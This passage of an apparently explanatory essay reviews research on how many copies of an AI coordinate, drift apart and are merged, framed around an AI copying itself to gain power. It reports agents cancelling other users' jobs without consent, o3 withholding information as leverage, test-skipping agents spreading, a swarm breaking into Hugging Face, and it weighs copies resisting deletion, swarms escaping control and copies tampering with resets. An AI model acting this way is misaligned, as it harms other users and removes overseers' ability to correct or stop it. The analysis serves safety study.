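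| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Release queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

For group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured one user's particular request about twice as often as the teams did.

Moving from one agent to a team gives each agent a different user, but it also divides the information and the work, so these gaps don't measure conflicting goals alone. Agents with the same goal would still have to exchange messages, and could still act before reading them. In the group orders, the agent placing the order had usually been sent the special request, but the request was in its context at that point in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases.

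The release queue is the best evidence of how much a common goal would help. On their own, the teams rarely put the most valuable corrections first. Paliskara and colleagues then gave every agent the release manager's order of priority and added a team leader, whose first message dropped the least important correction. These teams achieved 97 per cent of the best possible result, more than the single agent, though with only five runs of each scenario. Opus 5 agents did about as well with the priority order and no leader. Each agent still had its own user, but all of them now shared a description of what should happen.

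At the clinic, the agents tended to push too little for their own patients rather than compete too hard for them. Many Opus 5 agents booked their patients on a later day instead of moving a routine appointment, and Sonnet 5 agents often offered a waiting list or advice. When the agents were instructed to insist on a same-day visit, use information from other callers and book before ending the call, the Opus 5 teams' success rate rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent. The single agent, without those instructions, had succeeded 84.3 per cent of the time. Giving the agents different patients had therefore not made success especially difficult.

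Models also differed in how they treated other users. In the computing-budget scenarios, agents running the GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so an agent that leaves other users' jobs alone may reduce the group's output.

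Paliskara and colleagues are releasing 74 of the scenarios as MAMUBench, a benchmark for agents that serve different users. Running each scenario once with a team of Opus 5 agents uses about 3.4 billion tokens, which will limit who can repeat the work. The study compares teams to a single agent, not to human assistants, who might also struggle to divide a budget that is too small.

### Goals beneath the assigned task

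In all these experiments, the researchers gave the agents competing aims in their instructions. An AI that copied itself to gain power would write the instructions itself, and could tell every copy to work toward the same plan. The results suggest that it should, because copies will fight when given incompatible tasks, and can do better when they rank their priorities the same way. The results don't establish what copies would want if the instructions left them to decide.

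Copies that agree on a goal may also give less weight to principles that one of them would have followed alone. In another experiment, Anthropic simulated a consultancy and a software team, in which agents with different roles worked towards a common goal. Their solutions were more effective than a single agent's, but less ethical.

The Mythos 5 truces suggest that something in the weights can also override an assigned task. The copies often apologised and asked for a human, though they had no instruction to do either. They may have shared a reluctance to harm colleagues, or they may have concluded that nobody could finish the job while the fighting continued. Only the first explanation predicts that a copy would still hold back if it could win quickly and keep its advantage.

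A copy that lost the tournament also had only its task to lose. Suppose instead that an AI had enough computing power to run only half its copies, and a contest decided which ones to delete. The losers could easily accept deletion if they cared only about the plan, but they would have a reason to resist if each cared about its own survival.

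## What it costs copies to work together

An AI could give every copy the same plan and priorities, but the copies would still lose time working together. They would have to wait for one another's results, share what they had learned, and resolve conflicts when two of them change the same file. How much time they lose depends on the job, the number of copies and how they are organised.

### Work that has to wait

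Suppose a job takes one copy 100 hours. Any number of copies can share 95 hours of the work, but only one copy at a time can work on the other 5. With 10,000 copies, the shared part takes 34 seconds and the whole job takes just over five hours, so they finish slightly less than 20 times as fast as one copy.

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the general rule. If workers can split a share p of a job, n workers finish it faster than one worker by a factor of

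1/((1 − p) + p/n).

As n grows, the factor approaches 1/(1 − p) but never passes it.

| Share workers can split | 100 copies | 10,000 copies | 1,000,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 16.8 | 19.96 | 20.0 |
| 99% | 50.3 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| 99.9% | 91.0 | 909 | 999 |
| 100% | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

The law applies equally to people. A firm with 10,000 engineers would also finish the 95 per cent job less than 20 times as fast as one engineer would. But faster workers can shorten the part of the job that can't be divided. If each copy works ten times as fast as an engineer, the five hours that only one can work on shrink to half an hour.

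The law also concerns a single job of fixed size. An AI with 500 such jobs could put 20 copies on each and finish each about ten times as fast as one copy would. Its 10,000 copies would then do the work of about 5,100 copies working alone, compared with 20 if they all worked on one job.

In research, the work that has to wait is usually a chain of steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates swarms of agents on such tasks, modelled on two automated searches for better ways to train AI models. One search, for a language model, had about 723 steps in 17 layers, and its best training recipe lay 94 per cent of the way down. Chai assumes that a step takes one unit of time in the top layer and ten in the deepest, so a chain through all 17 layers takes 93.5 units, however many agents there are. The average step takes about four units,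 so one agent would need roughly 3,000 units to do all the work, and no swarm could finish much more than 30 times as fast. This estimate depends on the assumed step times, but it suggests that AI research may be a poor fit for a million copies working on one line of improvements.

### Passing on what a copy knows

Amdahl's law leaves out the extra work of splitting a job. In practice, a copy that takes over part of a job needs to know what the others have learned. Suppose a copy reads 50,000 tokens of code to find a fault that it could fix by writing 300 tokens. To hand the repair to another copy, it would have to explain what is wrong and where, which could easily take more than 300 tokens. The other copy would then have to read the explanation, and probably some of the code too. It takes less work for the copy that found the fault to fix it.

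Anthropic writes that, for AI agents in general, "transmitting context is about as costly as acting on it". Human organisations may spend a lot of time in meetings before they start work, which makes sense because an hour's discussion can prevent a month of misdirected effort. But an agent might be able to redo the work in the time it would take to discuss it.

A copy that understands a program can branch into 100 copies that all understand it, so it doesn't have to explain the program to them. But each copy still has to write down what it learns afterwards and read what the others have written.

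Written messages also lose detail. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) note that a single agent keeps everything it has done in one record, whereas members of a team must compress what they know into messages. They call the resulting loss a "coordination tax" and ran a large experiment to find out when the benefits of a team outweigh it.

### When a team does better than one agent

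Kim and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of model, task set and way of organising the agents. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: independent agents whose answers were joined without being compared, agents under a coordinator, agents that debated as equals, and a hybrid with both a coordinator and direct messages between agents. Every arrangement had the same tools and the same total computation budget, so each team had to divide that budget among its members.

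The table shows the single agent's success rate and how much higher or lower the best and worst kinds of team scored, as a percentage of that rate.

| Tasks | Single agent's success | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line computing | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
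| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents on average, but the results differed greatly depending on whether the job could be divided. In the financial tasks, one agent could study news and regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, and the coordinator combined their findings. A single agent had to study the same sources in turn and ran out of budget before it had covered them well.

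In Minecraft, a single agent could make a wall in three steps: look up the recipe, put the materials in place and craft the object. A team with a coordinator assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent's work was needed, and the messages took up computation that the agents could have used for thinking.

Single agents took an average of 7.2 turns, each a round of reasoning and response, while teams with a coordinator took 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3. Across the arrangements, turns grew roughly in proportion to (n + 0.5)^1.724, where n is the number of agents. At that rate, doubling a large team multiplies its turns by about 3.3, a little less than the fourfold rise in possible pairs of agents. Kim and colleagues extrapolate to 157 turns for ten agents. Their main experiments used at most four agents,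 so the curve is weak evidence about a workforce of thousands, where communication between members would probably be more restricted.

Kim and colleagues also used the records of each run to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. On a scale where a single agent scores 1, teams with a coordinator scored 4.4, teams of equals 7.8 and independent agents 17.2. Failure rates differed much less. Independent agents failed 63.0 per cent of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53.4 per cent for single agents, and teams with a coordinator failed 53.7 per cent. A coordinator was especially useful for catching omissions, in which an agent ignored something already established. These errors occurred at a rate of 8.3 per cent with a coordinator and 24.1 per cent in independent teams, where nobody checked.

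The most reliable predictor of whether a team would help was how well one agent did alone. Once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time, adding agents tended to make results worse. This rule held in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task set that Kim and colleagues used to check it. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, describes the threshold as a practical rule for choosing between one agent and several, not a universal principle. Better models may still benefit from teams, because people will also give them harder jobs.

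Because the experiment fixed the total amount of computation, its results apply less well to an AI that has just gained 10,000 computers and can run another copy without taking computation from the first. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) cites a case in which a team used more computation than a single agent. Claude Research, an Anthropic product in which several agents investigate a question together, scored 90.2 per cent higher than a single agent on the company's internal test while using 3.75 times as many tokens. Epoch AI adds that a single agent would have struggled to use that many tokens well, because models handle very long contexts poorly. A team can therefore be the best way to use a large amount of computation even if it is inefficient with a small amount.

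Kim and colleagues divided up the work in most of their teams. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, tested pure discussion, in which one to eight copies of a model worked on the same question. The copies took turns speaking for three rounds, each reading everything said before, and then one copy gave the final answer. Eight copies produce 24 messages and together have to read 276, counting a message each time a copy reads it. Two copies have to read only 15.

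As copies were added, the accuracy of larger models often rose at first and then fell. In one test, Qwen2.5-72B answered 60.8 per cent of algebra questions correctly with two copies, 72.5 per cent with four and 64.7 per cent with eight. Li and colleagues had padded the discussions with neutral text to the same length for every group, so the decline can't be due only to longer contexts. Smaller models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, mostly became less accurate as soon as a second copy was added.

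These results may not hold for today's models, which are far stronger than the 2024 models tested. The samples were also small. Each group answered 17 questions per subject three times, so the drop from four copies to eight was from 37 correct answers out of 51 to 33. In a different system, where copies debated more freely, algebra scores fell further, from 75 per cent with five copies to 50 per cent with six. No copy had a separate part of the work to do, so the experiment is better evidence about how copies discuss a shared question than about how they divide up work.

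### Adding more agents

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested ten agents in a setting with almost no obstacles to working together. Each agent had two tasks at a time, and each task required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. A public list showed who had what. Agents could send unlimited messages without penalty, kept any information they shared, and had instructions to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds by always asking for what it needed, sharing when asked and submitting finished work.

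Teams of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents completed 161 tasks, while teams of OpenAI's o3 completed 34. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated half of each exchange. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95 per cent of the program's result, so it could do the work. When software made the requests and the agents only had to answer, o3 reached 15 per cent, even though the agents had been told to pursue a common goal. In its private reasoning, it described one fact as "a great bargaining chip", though there was nothing to bargain for. A bonus for sharing, worth a tenth of a task's value, almost tripled o3's output.

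Gemini 2.5 Pro did share information. It reached 99 per cent when it only had to answer requests, so most of its shortfall came from how it asked for information. Its results are therefore a better measure of how much coordination reduces performance when agents do help one another.

Yadav and colleagues then doubled the number of agents to 20, which raised the program's result from 204 tasks to 400.

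| Model | Tasks, 10 agents | Tasks, 20 agents | Increase in output | Share of the program's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 293 | 1.82 times | 79%, then 73% |
| o3-mini | 103 | 187 | 1.82 times | 50%, then 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 204 | 1.54 times | 65%, then 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84 | 82 | 0.97 times | 41%, then 20% |

The paper also reports a much steeper decline in what it calls pipeline efficiency, from 99.8 per cent with ten agents to 73.2 per cent with 20 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the figures for ten agents measure how many tasks the agents submitted once they had the information, while those for 20 are total tasks divided by 400, so the share of the program's result is a fairer comparison.

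When the number of agents doubled from ten to 20, most of the models produced less than twice as much, but still a good deal more. In Erdil and Besiroglu's growth model, with their usual assumptions, returns to computing stop increasing if doubling the copies multiplies output by only 1.41. Of the eight models, only DeepSeek-R1 fell below that level, and its results varied widely between runs. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier, and a single doubling from ten agents doesn't show whether the losses would become severe at 1,000.

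In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (November 2026), Wu, Liang and Hu had teams of up to 32 agents build eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library catalogue, using a version of Moonshot's Kimi K2. Tokens per agent fell until teams reached about eight agents and then rose, so beyond that size total token use grew faster than the number of agents. If the agents had simply divided a fixed amount of work, tokens per agent would have kept falling.

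Wu and colleagues compare this to Brooks's law, which is about when a project will be finished, but their test of team size counted only tokens. It doesn't show that eight agents build an application faster or better than 32. Wu and colleagues also couldn't separate the tokens agents used for messages from those they used for programming.

They also tried a remedy that Brooks had proposed for human programmers, a "surgical team" in which specialists work through a coordinator and seldom talk directly to one another. The team completed 85.7 per cent of the required functions, while Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, completed 82.0 per cent using about as many tokens. The team was slower, averaging 214.5 seconds against Claude Code's 159.7, though most of the difference came from one application.

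### Swarms on large software projects

Larger swarms have worked on whole programs, where agents constantly depend on one another's code. Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, at first let agents of equal status pick tasks from a shared file. Each agent had to lock the file while using it, so that no two agents would take the same task. Agents held the locks too long or failed to release them, so 20 agents slowed to the pace of two or three. The slowdown came from the locks rather than the job itself.

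Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes how Cursor later tested an older swarm against a redesigned one. Each had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, without seeing the original code or the tests. Both used the same model, Grok 4.5. The older swarm saved 68,000 changes in two hours and ran into more than 70,000 conflicts between changes. One file, edited by 1,173 agents, accounted for 7,771 of those conflicts. Cursor paused the run before the end of its second hour of active work. The new swarm had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours, by which time its database passed 80 per cent of the tests.

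The fixes were organisational. In the new swarm, some agents plan and others carry out the plans. Planners must settle each design question before they hand out the work. When a file grows too large, an agent can flag it, and another agent splits it up. A neutral agent resolves conflicts, because the two agents involved would each have to stop and absorb the other's context. When agents handled conflicts themselves, they usually overwrote the other's change or abandoned their own.

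Cursor sells the kind of system it was testing, but the comparison is useful because the model stayed the same. Most of the old swarm's conflicts were evidently avoidable. The redesign also cut wasted work. With Claude Fable 5 as the planner and a cheaper model as the worker, both swarms eventually passed every test, but the old one wrote 64,305 lines of code for the database engine, while the new one wrote 9,908.

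Anthropic's flaw-hunting experiment used a task that is much easier to divide. In it, 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 open-source programs for security flaws. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents working independently, each assigned a section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million tokens.

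The swarm found about three times as many flaws per token, but it could also search anywhere, and about half of the flaws it found lay outside the core sections of code that the independent agents had been told to examine. Within those sections, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Communication therefore did not make the agents clearly better at searching the same code, but it did not slow them down either, and the swarm kept finding flaws at a roughly constant rate. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. The swarm's agents also built their own tools and began to specialise, which Anthropic expects will give swarms an advantage in future.

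When agents search for flaws separately, one that misses a flaw doesn't hinder the others' searches. To study work in which agents depend more on each other, Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a web-based text fantasy game. Each agent worked on its own virtual machine and proposed changes to a shared codebase. Anthropic counted how many proposals the swarm accepted and measured how much of each agent's code was in files that other agents had also helped write.

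Larger swarms accepted a smaller share of their agents' proposals. The drop was steepest for the oldest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In the 80-agent swarms, their agents made 876 and 980 proposals, but few made it into the game. The agents gave up on many that conflicted with one another. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their proposals accepted, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 had both a high acceptance rate and a good deal of shared code.

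None of this produced a good game. The games ran at unplayable speeds and had baffling controls. Appointing one agent as chief executive, or telling the agents which teams to form, made little difference. Anthropic attributes the poor quality to the models' taste, so coordination problems can't account for all of it. Keeping to separate files is a sensible way to avoid conflicts, and human programmers do it too, but it becomes a problem when the parts need to fit together and nobody has worked on both.

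### Comparing copies with human teams

None of these experiments had people do the same tasks, so they can't show whether copies lose more to coordination than people do. Brooks's figures from IBM suggest that people can lose a great deal too, though the figures partly reflect harder programs. Some of the gaps between agent teams also partly reflect harder tasks.

Anthropic says that agents' habit of isolating themselves and failing to combine their work roughly mirrors how people fail to coordinate, while Lin reports failures that human teams don't routinely meet. These arise because the new swarm can save about 1,000 changes a second. Human teams rely on code review, clear ownership and regular meetings, all designed for a slower pace. But several of Cursor's solutions, such as written design decisions and a neutral party to settle disputes, are practices people already use, and agents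 can carry them out at their own speed.

### Whether training will lower the cost

Anthropic's game experiment suggests that newer models coordinate better, but more capable models don't always do so. In Yadav and colleagues' experiment, o3 completed a third as many tasks as o3-mini, a weaker model, and a model's general ability was almost unrelated to its result. Sonnet 5 also shared code more successfully than Mythos Preview, which is more capable in other respects, and Anthropic doesn't explain why.

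Epoch AI argues that developers will train models directly to work together. In 2025, most teams of agents relied on elaborate instructions that set each agent's role and even the number of agents. Epoch AI compares these instructions to the phrase "let's think step by step", which users once added to questions to get better answers, until developers trained models to reason without it. In the same way, developers could have copies practise jobs together, reward them when the whole team does well, and let them learn how many agents to start, how to divide a task and how to avoid interfering with one another. Doubleword, which sells access to AI models, describes an early example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, whose coordinator was trained to start specialised sub-agents and run them in parallel.

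The argument is strongest for the coordination problems that Cursor reduced by reorganising its swarm. If better rules can prevent tens of thousands of conflicts without any change to the model, training could plausibly teach copies to follow such rules without being told. It could also teach them to recognise jobs like the Minecraft wall, where working as a team doesn't help. Training can't let copies start a step before they have the result it depends on, but it may help them find a plan with fewer such steps.

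How much the remaining overhead matters depends on what share of valuable work divides into parts that need little shared context. Epoch AI believes that most economically important tasks do, but calls the exact share an open question. For tasks that need more shared context, Kim and colleagues, like Patel, suggest that agents might exchange internal representations instead of words. That could make context much easier to pass on if the copies stay similar enough.

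## Whether copies stay alike as they learn

Copies that exchange internal representations, or that rely on making the same choices, have to stay similar for as long as they work together. Drift, the growing difference between copies, has three main causes: each copy builds up its own context, an employer may train copies further on different work, and an AI may alter its own successors.

### How copies drift apart

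Copies given the same task can diverge within a few steps. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, gave four models the same 200 research questions ten times each. The agents could search for documents, read them and answer. Over ten runs of a question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions and Llama 3.1 70B followed 4.2. Pairs of Llama runs matched 38 per cent of the time at the first step and 13 per cent at the third, while pairs of Claude runs still matched 74 per cent of the time at the second. Questions that took more steps produced more distinct sequences.

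Suppose two copies have a 98 per cent chance of choosing alike at each step. They will probably have made all the same choices after ten steps (82 per cent), but probably not after a hundred (13 per cent). Once they split, they read different files, which gives them more reasons to disagree. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) also note, in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, that differences between runs from an identical state compound over time. This is how 18 of Anthropic's 30 agents could pick the same branch name in their first minutes and still have little in common hours later.

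However, different routes can lead to the same mistake. When Mehta took the majority answer of three runs, accuracy rose by no more than two percentage points, because an early wrong step often committed the agent to a wrong answer. Sixty-one per cent of Claude's errors were on questions where its ten runs had taken at most two paths.

Further training changes the weights themselves. In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained six copies of one model on different kinds of work. They then compared each copy's 32 most likely tokens with the original model's at the same point in a text. Identical weights would give identical lists, but the perception specialist's list overlapped with the original's by 86 per cent and the general reasoning specialist's by 69 per cent.

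An AI that designs improved successors faces a harder version of the problem. If it replaces its 10,000 copies gradually, two versions with different weights have to work side by side, but if it replaces them all at once, any flaw its tests missed will be in every copy. The AI also has to test the aims of each modified successor.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A single model can also be incoherent, in the sense that it fails differently each time it tries the same task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by dividing a model's error into two parts:

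error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the truth, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their own average. Suppose the right answer is 100 and a model answers 104 half the time and 116 the other half. Its average is 110, so the squared bias is 100. Each answer is 6 away from that average, so the variance is 36. The total error is the sum of the two, 136, and variance makes up 26 per cent of it. Hägele and colleagues call this share "error-incoherence". A model that always answered 110 would score 0, and one that answered 90 and 110 equally often would score 100 per cent.

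Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers to each question from Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. In every setting, the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions also take longer, so the researchers split the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was less consistent, though about equally accurate.

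Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions, but equally or less consistent on the hardest questions, where the results were quite noisy.

The study drew strong objections. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that because the measure is a share of a model's error, a model with almost no error could still score as highly incoherent, and that a rock would count as perfectly coherent. It also argues that larger models were equally or more coherent in most of the experiments. In reply, a member of the research team agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for AI safety, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for the measure. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests a different reason for the effect of length,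 that a long argument can plausibly justify more of the available answers than a short one, whichever model is reasoning.

The narrower measure is the useful one for a workforce of copies because it concerns whether copies given the same job fail in the same way. Even if the questions cause the variation, the copies still give different answers. However, the models are old, since Anthropic dates the research to the summer of 2025.

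Averaging several answers reduces only the part of the error that varies between them, as Hägele and colleagues confirmed with OpenAI's o4-mini. Averaging can't undo an email already sent or a file already deleted, so copies would have to compare their decisions before acting.

### Resetting or learning

Shulman's proposal to regularly reset copies to a tested saved state would limit drift, but each reset erases what the copy has learned. If a job takes 10 hours to learn, a copy reset every 100 hours is productive for 90 of them, while a copy reset every 12 hours is productive for only two, about 17 per cent of the time.

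An employer should reset as rarely as possible on those figures, but long runs can go wrong. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of research on agents that work for long periods, describes a test in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business in runs of more than 20 million tokens. Capable models usually made a profit, but every model had some runs that derailed, and those runs rarely recovered. The failures were not clearly linked to how full the model's context was.

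Suppose that each hour, 1% of the working copies derail and produce nothing until their next reset. The best interval between resets is then about 50 hours.

| Hours between resets | Productive time if no copy derails | Productive time if 1 in 100 derails each hour |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 17% | 15% |
| 50 | 80% | 60% |
| 100 | 90% | 54% |
| 500 | 98% | 18% |

The derailment rate is invented. A supervisor that noticed derailed copies could reset only those. As Shulman suggests, the employer could also save a copy after its 10 hours of learning and return to that state each time, but the saved state goes out of date. If each day's changes at work take 12 minutes to read about, a copy restored from a state 30 days old needs six hours to catch up. Restoring it also erases any better methods it found in those 30 days, which is the loss of innovation that Hanson objected to.

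A natural compromise is to reset the copy and give its replacement a set of notes, but the notes can pass on the drift. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents managed a fictional hedge fund with instructions to maximise profits. Recent agents kept to that goal under pressure, but they often abandoned it when their context included the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted.

Notes can also omit important information. Agents on long jobs compress their earlier context to make room, and *The Horizon Gap* warns that this can delete safety rules. For example, a copy that spends a month on page layouts might drop a rule against touching customers' payment details because it seems irrelevant, then later need to change the payment page. Ten thousand copies that started with the same rule could lose it at different times.

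### Putting separate experience back together

Some writers on AI expect drift to matter little because digital minds can fork and merge. On this view, a copy that masters contract law will copy the relevant weights to the others. Sceptics reply that pasting one copy's context into another works only until the second copy's context is full, and that training a model on new material can make it forget old material. Defenders answer that most jobs need little special knowledge beyond who the colleagues and customers are and what they want, so a summary would usually be enough. Research in 2026 has tested three ways of combining what copies learn: sharing notes, training one model on all the copies' skills, and merging weights.

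Shared notes help a little. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents serving different users pool what they had learned about doing tasks. On a test of using websites, four models chose the right step 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points more often with the pooled notes than with notes from their own user's history alone, which had already added more than 6 points. The agents had no earlier experience of the sites they were tested on, which favours sharing, and the benefit was largest where an agent had little relevant experience of its own.

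Pooling users' preferences as well as methods did not help on average. A procedure for testing code may suit everyone in a company, but one employee's rule for naming files may annoy another. *MemCo* (2026) makes a similar point, that the value of shared experience depends on the receiving agent's environment.

Training a single model on all the specialists' skills works much better, at least when there are only a few specialists. Liang and colleagues tried to put the abilities of their six specialists back into the model the specialists had branched from. In the most successful method, the model writes its own answer to a question, and the specialist in that subject supplies the probabilities it would have given to each next token. Training then moves the model's probabilities towards the specialist's. The table shows how much of the specialists' average improvement each method recovered.

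| Method | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| Training on the specialists' correct answers | 11% |
| Averaging the weights | 24% |
| Best method of merging weights | 42% |
| Best earlier version of training with specialists | 80% |
| Liang and colleagues' full method | 97% |

The 97 per cent is a share of a small improvement, since the specialists had gained an average of only 3.6 points. The method also needs a set of questions that a specialist can answer and the original model can't. Such questions exist for mathematics, but a copy that has spent a month learning one customer's habits has no such set to pass on. Developers already use this approach in their products. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes combining twelve specialists, each with 250 billion parameters.

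Merging weights takes the least compute of any approach because it needs little or no further training. It can work because, as *USA* (2026) explains, models trained from the same starting point tend to stay in a connected region of good weight settings, so a point between two models is often a good model too. But averaging can undo earlier progress. When Liang and colleagues averaged their specialists with the original model, the result was worse than the original at general reasoning and at business tasks that required tools.

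How long copies have trained apart affects how well they can be merged. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) trained small models separately on mathematics, programming, following instructions, other languages and safety. They saved each specialist at several points, from a quarter of its optimal training length to five times that length. Plain averaging of the weights worked best with specialists that had stopped early, and it had lost 14 to 23 percentage points of accuracy by the longest training. Another method, TIES, discards the smallest weight changes and resolves conflicts where specialists moved a weight in opposite directions, then averages the rest. It worked best with specialists trained well past their own optimum.

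Some combinations of models lose skills even with better merging methods. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, merged 25 groups of eight specialist models. In two thirds of the groups, at least one skill lost more than 30 per cent of its score, and only one group kept every skill within 10 per cent of its original score. In a separate test, averaging eight versions of a 14-billion-parameter model lowered its accuracy at judging the tone of film reviews from 97 to 95 per cent, but its accuracy at working out what pronouns refer to fell from 85 to 13 per cent. The mix of tasks mattered much more than the merging method, apparently because some tasks lead models to represent the same information in incompatible ways.

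Methods for merging models are improving. In *Essential Subspace Merging for Multi-Task Learning* (2026), five specialist models scored an average of 48.5. Merging them by plain averaging scored 33.3, and a new merging method scored 45.4. A version that also keeps some specialist parts and chooses among them for each task scored 47.6. However, testing skills separately may overstate how well merged models perform. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that many reported gains shrink when a task requires several of the merged skills together.

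Each of these experiments combined five to twelve models, far fewer than 10,000. *USA* also cites a finding that each additional specialist brings less benefit than the last. Copies could avoid the problem by averaging every small update, as Genewein and colleagues describe, because their weights would then never diverge. But they would have to exchange updates constantly, and none could have weights specialised for its own job.

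### Whether knowledge brings values with it

In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) considered what might happen if people could join their brains, or software copies of them. An economist joined to a physicist could notice a link between the two subjects that neither would have known to ask about. Ordinary messages can't easily provide this benefit, because the sender has to know what is worth sending.

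Sotala and Valpola also list reasons to refuse to merge. Two minds that both want to promote communism might merge, then find after more study that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. An enemy might build a mind with a hidden flaw and send it to join a rival group. Sotala and Valpola leave open whether a mind can pass on its knowledge without passing on its values. If it can't, a copy whose aims changed while it worked alone could change the aims of every copy that absorbs its experience.

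Current models offer some evidence that merging can affect skills and values differently. Kozodoi and colleagues merged specialist models, including one trained on safety data, and tested how often the merged models refused harmful requests. At the largest model size, those merged by plain averaging refused at most 26 per cent of the requests, while those merged with TIES refused up to 69 per cent. Refusing harmful requests is only a small part of what people mean by values. But an AI that merged its copies and checked only their skills could lose a restraint without detecting the loss.

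### Selection among copies

Once copies differ, some will spread more than others, even if no agent is trying to spread. Suppose the managers of a workforce of 10,000 agents want tested work but keep copying whichever agent finishes fastest, and one agent is fast because it skips its tests. If agents that skip tests grow in number 1 per cent faster each day than the rest, they will make up about an eighth of the workforce after two years and 84 per cent after three.

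Selection could be much faster than this. Sotala and Valpola imagine a profession in which the best worker is 0.1 per cent better than the second best and is willing to be copied without limit. Every employer might then choose copies of the best worker, turning that difference in skill into a "multimillionfold" difference in numbers. They also expect broad aims to do better than narrow ones, because a mind that wants only to replicate has more options than one that must protect a particular landmark.

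In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson applies similar reasoning to swarms that escape human control. An agent with an ambitious goal needs more computing power and help than it has, so it is more likely to recruit others. Within a swarm, an agent that happens to acquire a more ambitious goal has more reason to spread it. When people or accidents destroy some swarms, those with the most persistent goals are the most likely to survive.

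Anderson calls the second step, drift within a swarm, more speculative than the rest, and there is little evidence for it. The swarm of OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face kept to the modest goal of finding the answers to its own test. The last step is also open to doubt, because a modest goal may survive a purge by attracting less attention. And selection works only on differences that pass from one copy to the next. If every new copy starts from the same weights with an empty context, a change in one agent is lost when that agent stops running. Only changes in shared files, messages and retrained weights can spread.

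The closest biological parallel is cancer, which arises among the nearly identical cells of one body. Each cell division copies billions of letters of DNA, and a few errors get through. If an error makes a cell divide more often, that cell's descendants become more common, and further errors can speed up the process. The cells have no goal, but they can kill the body they depend on.

Bodies have several defences against cancer. Enzymes repair damaged DNA, and a badly damaged cell usually stops dividing or destroys itself. Most cells can divide only a limited number of times. In the skin and gut, where wear is greatest, short-lived cells form the exposed surface, and a small, protected stock of stem cells replaces them. Elephants have about 20 copies of a gene that helps damaged cells destroy themselves, while people have one. This may be why elephants do not get more cancer than people despite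 their size. These defences are good but incomplete, and about two in five Americans are diagnosed with cancer at some point in their lives.

Shulman's superorganism resembles the skin, with short-lived workers and a protected original. Its large advantage over a body is that a computer can check that a copied file matches the original exactly, so accidental errors in the weights need not build up. Its weakness is that copies, unlike cells, can plan, and a copy that wanted to last could try to alter the original file or the program that carries out the resets.

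### Drift in human institutions

Organisations change their aims too. The American charity now called the March of Dimes was founded in 1938 to fight polio. When vaccines had largely brought the disease under control, it turned to birth defects instead of closing. New staff bring their own views, long-serving staff forget why a rule exists, and departments come to value their own survival.

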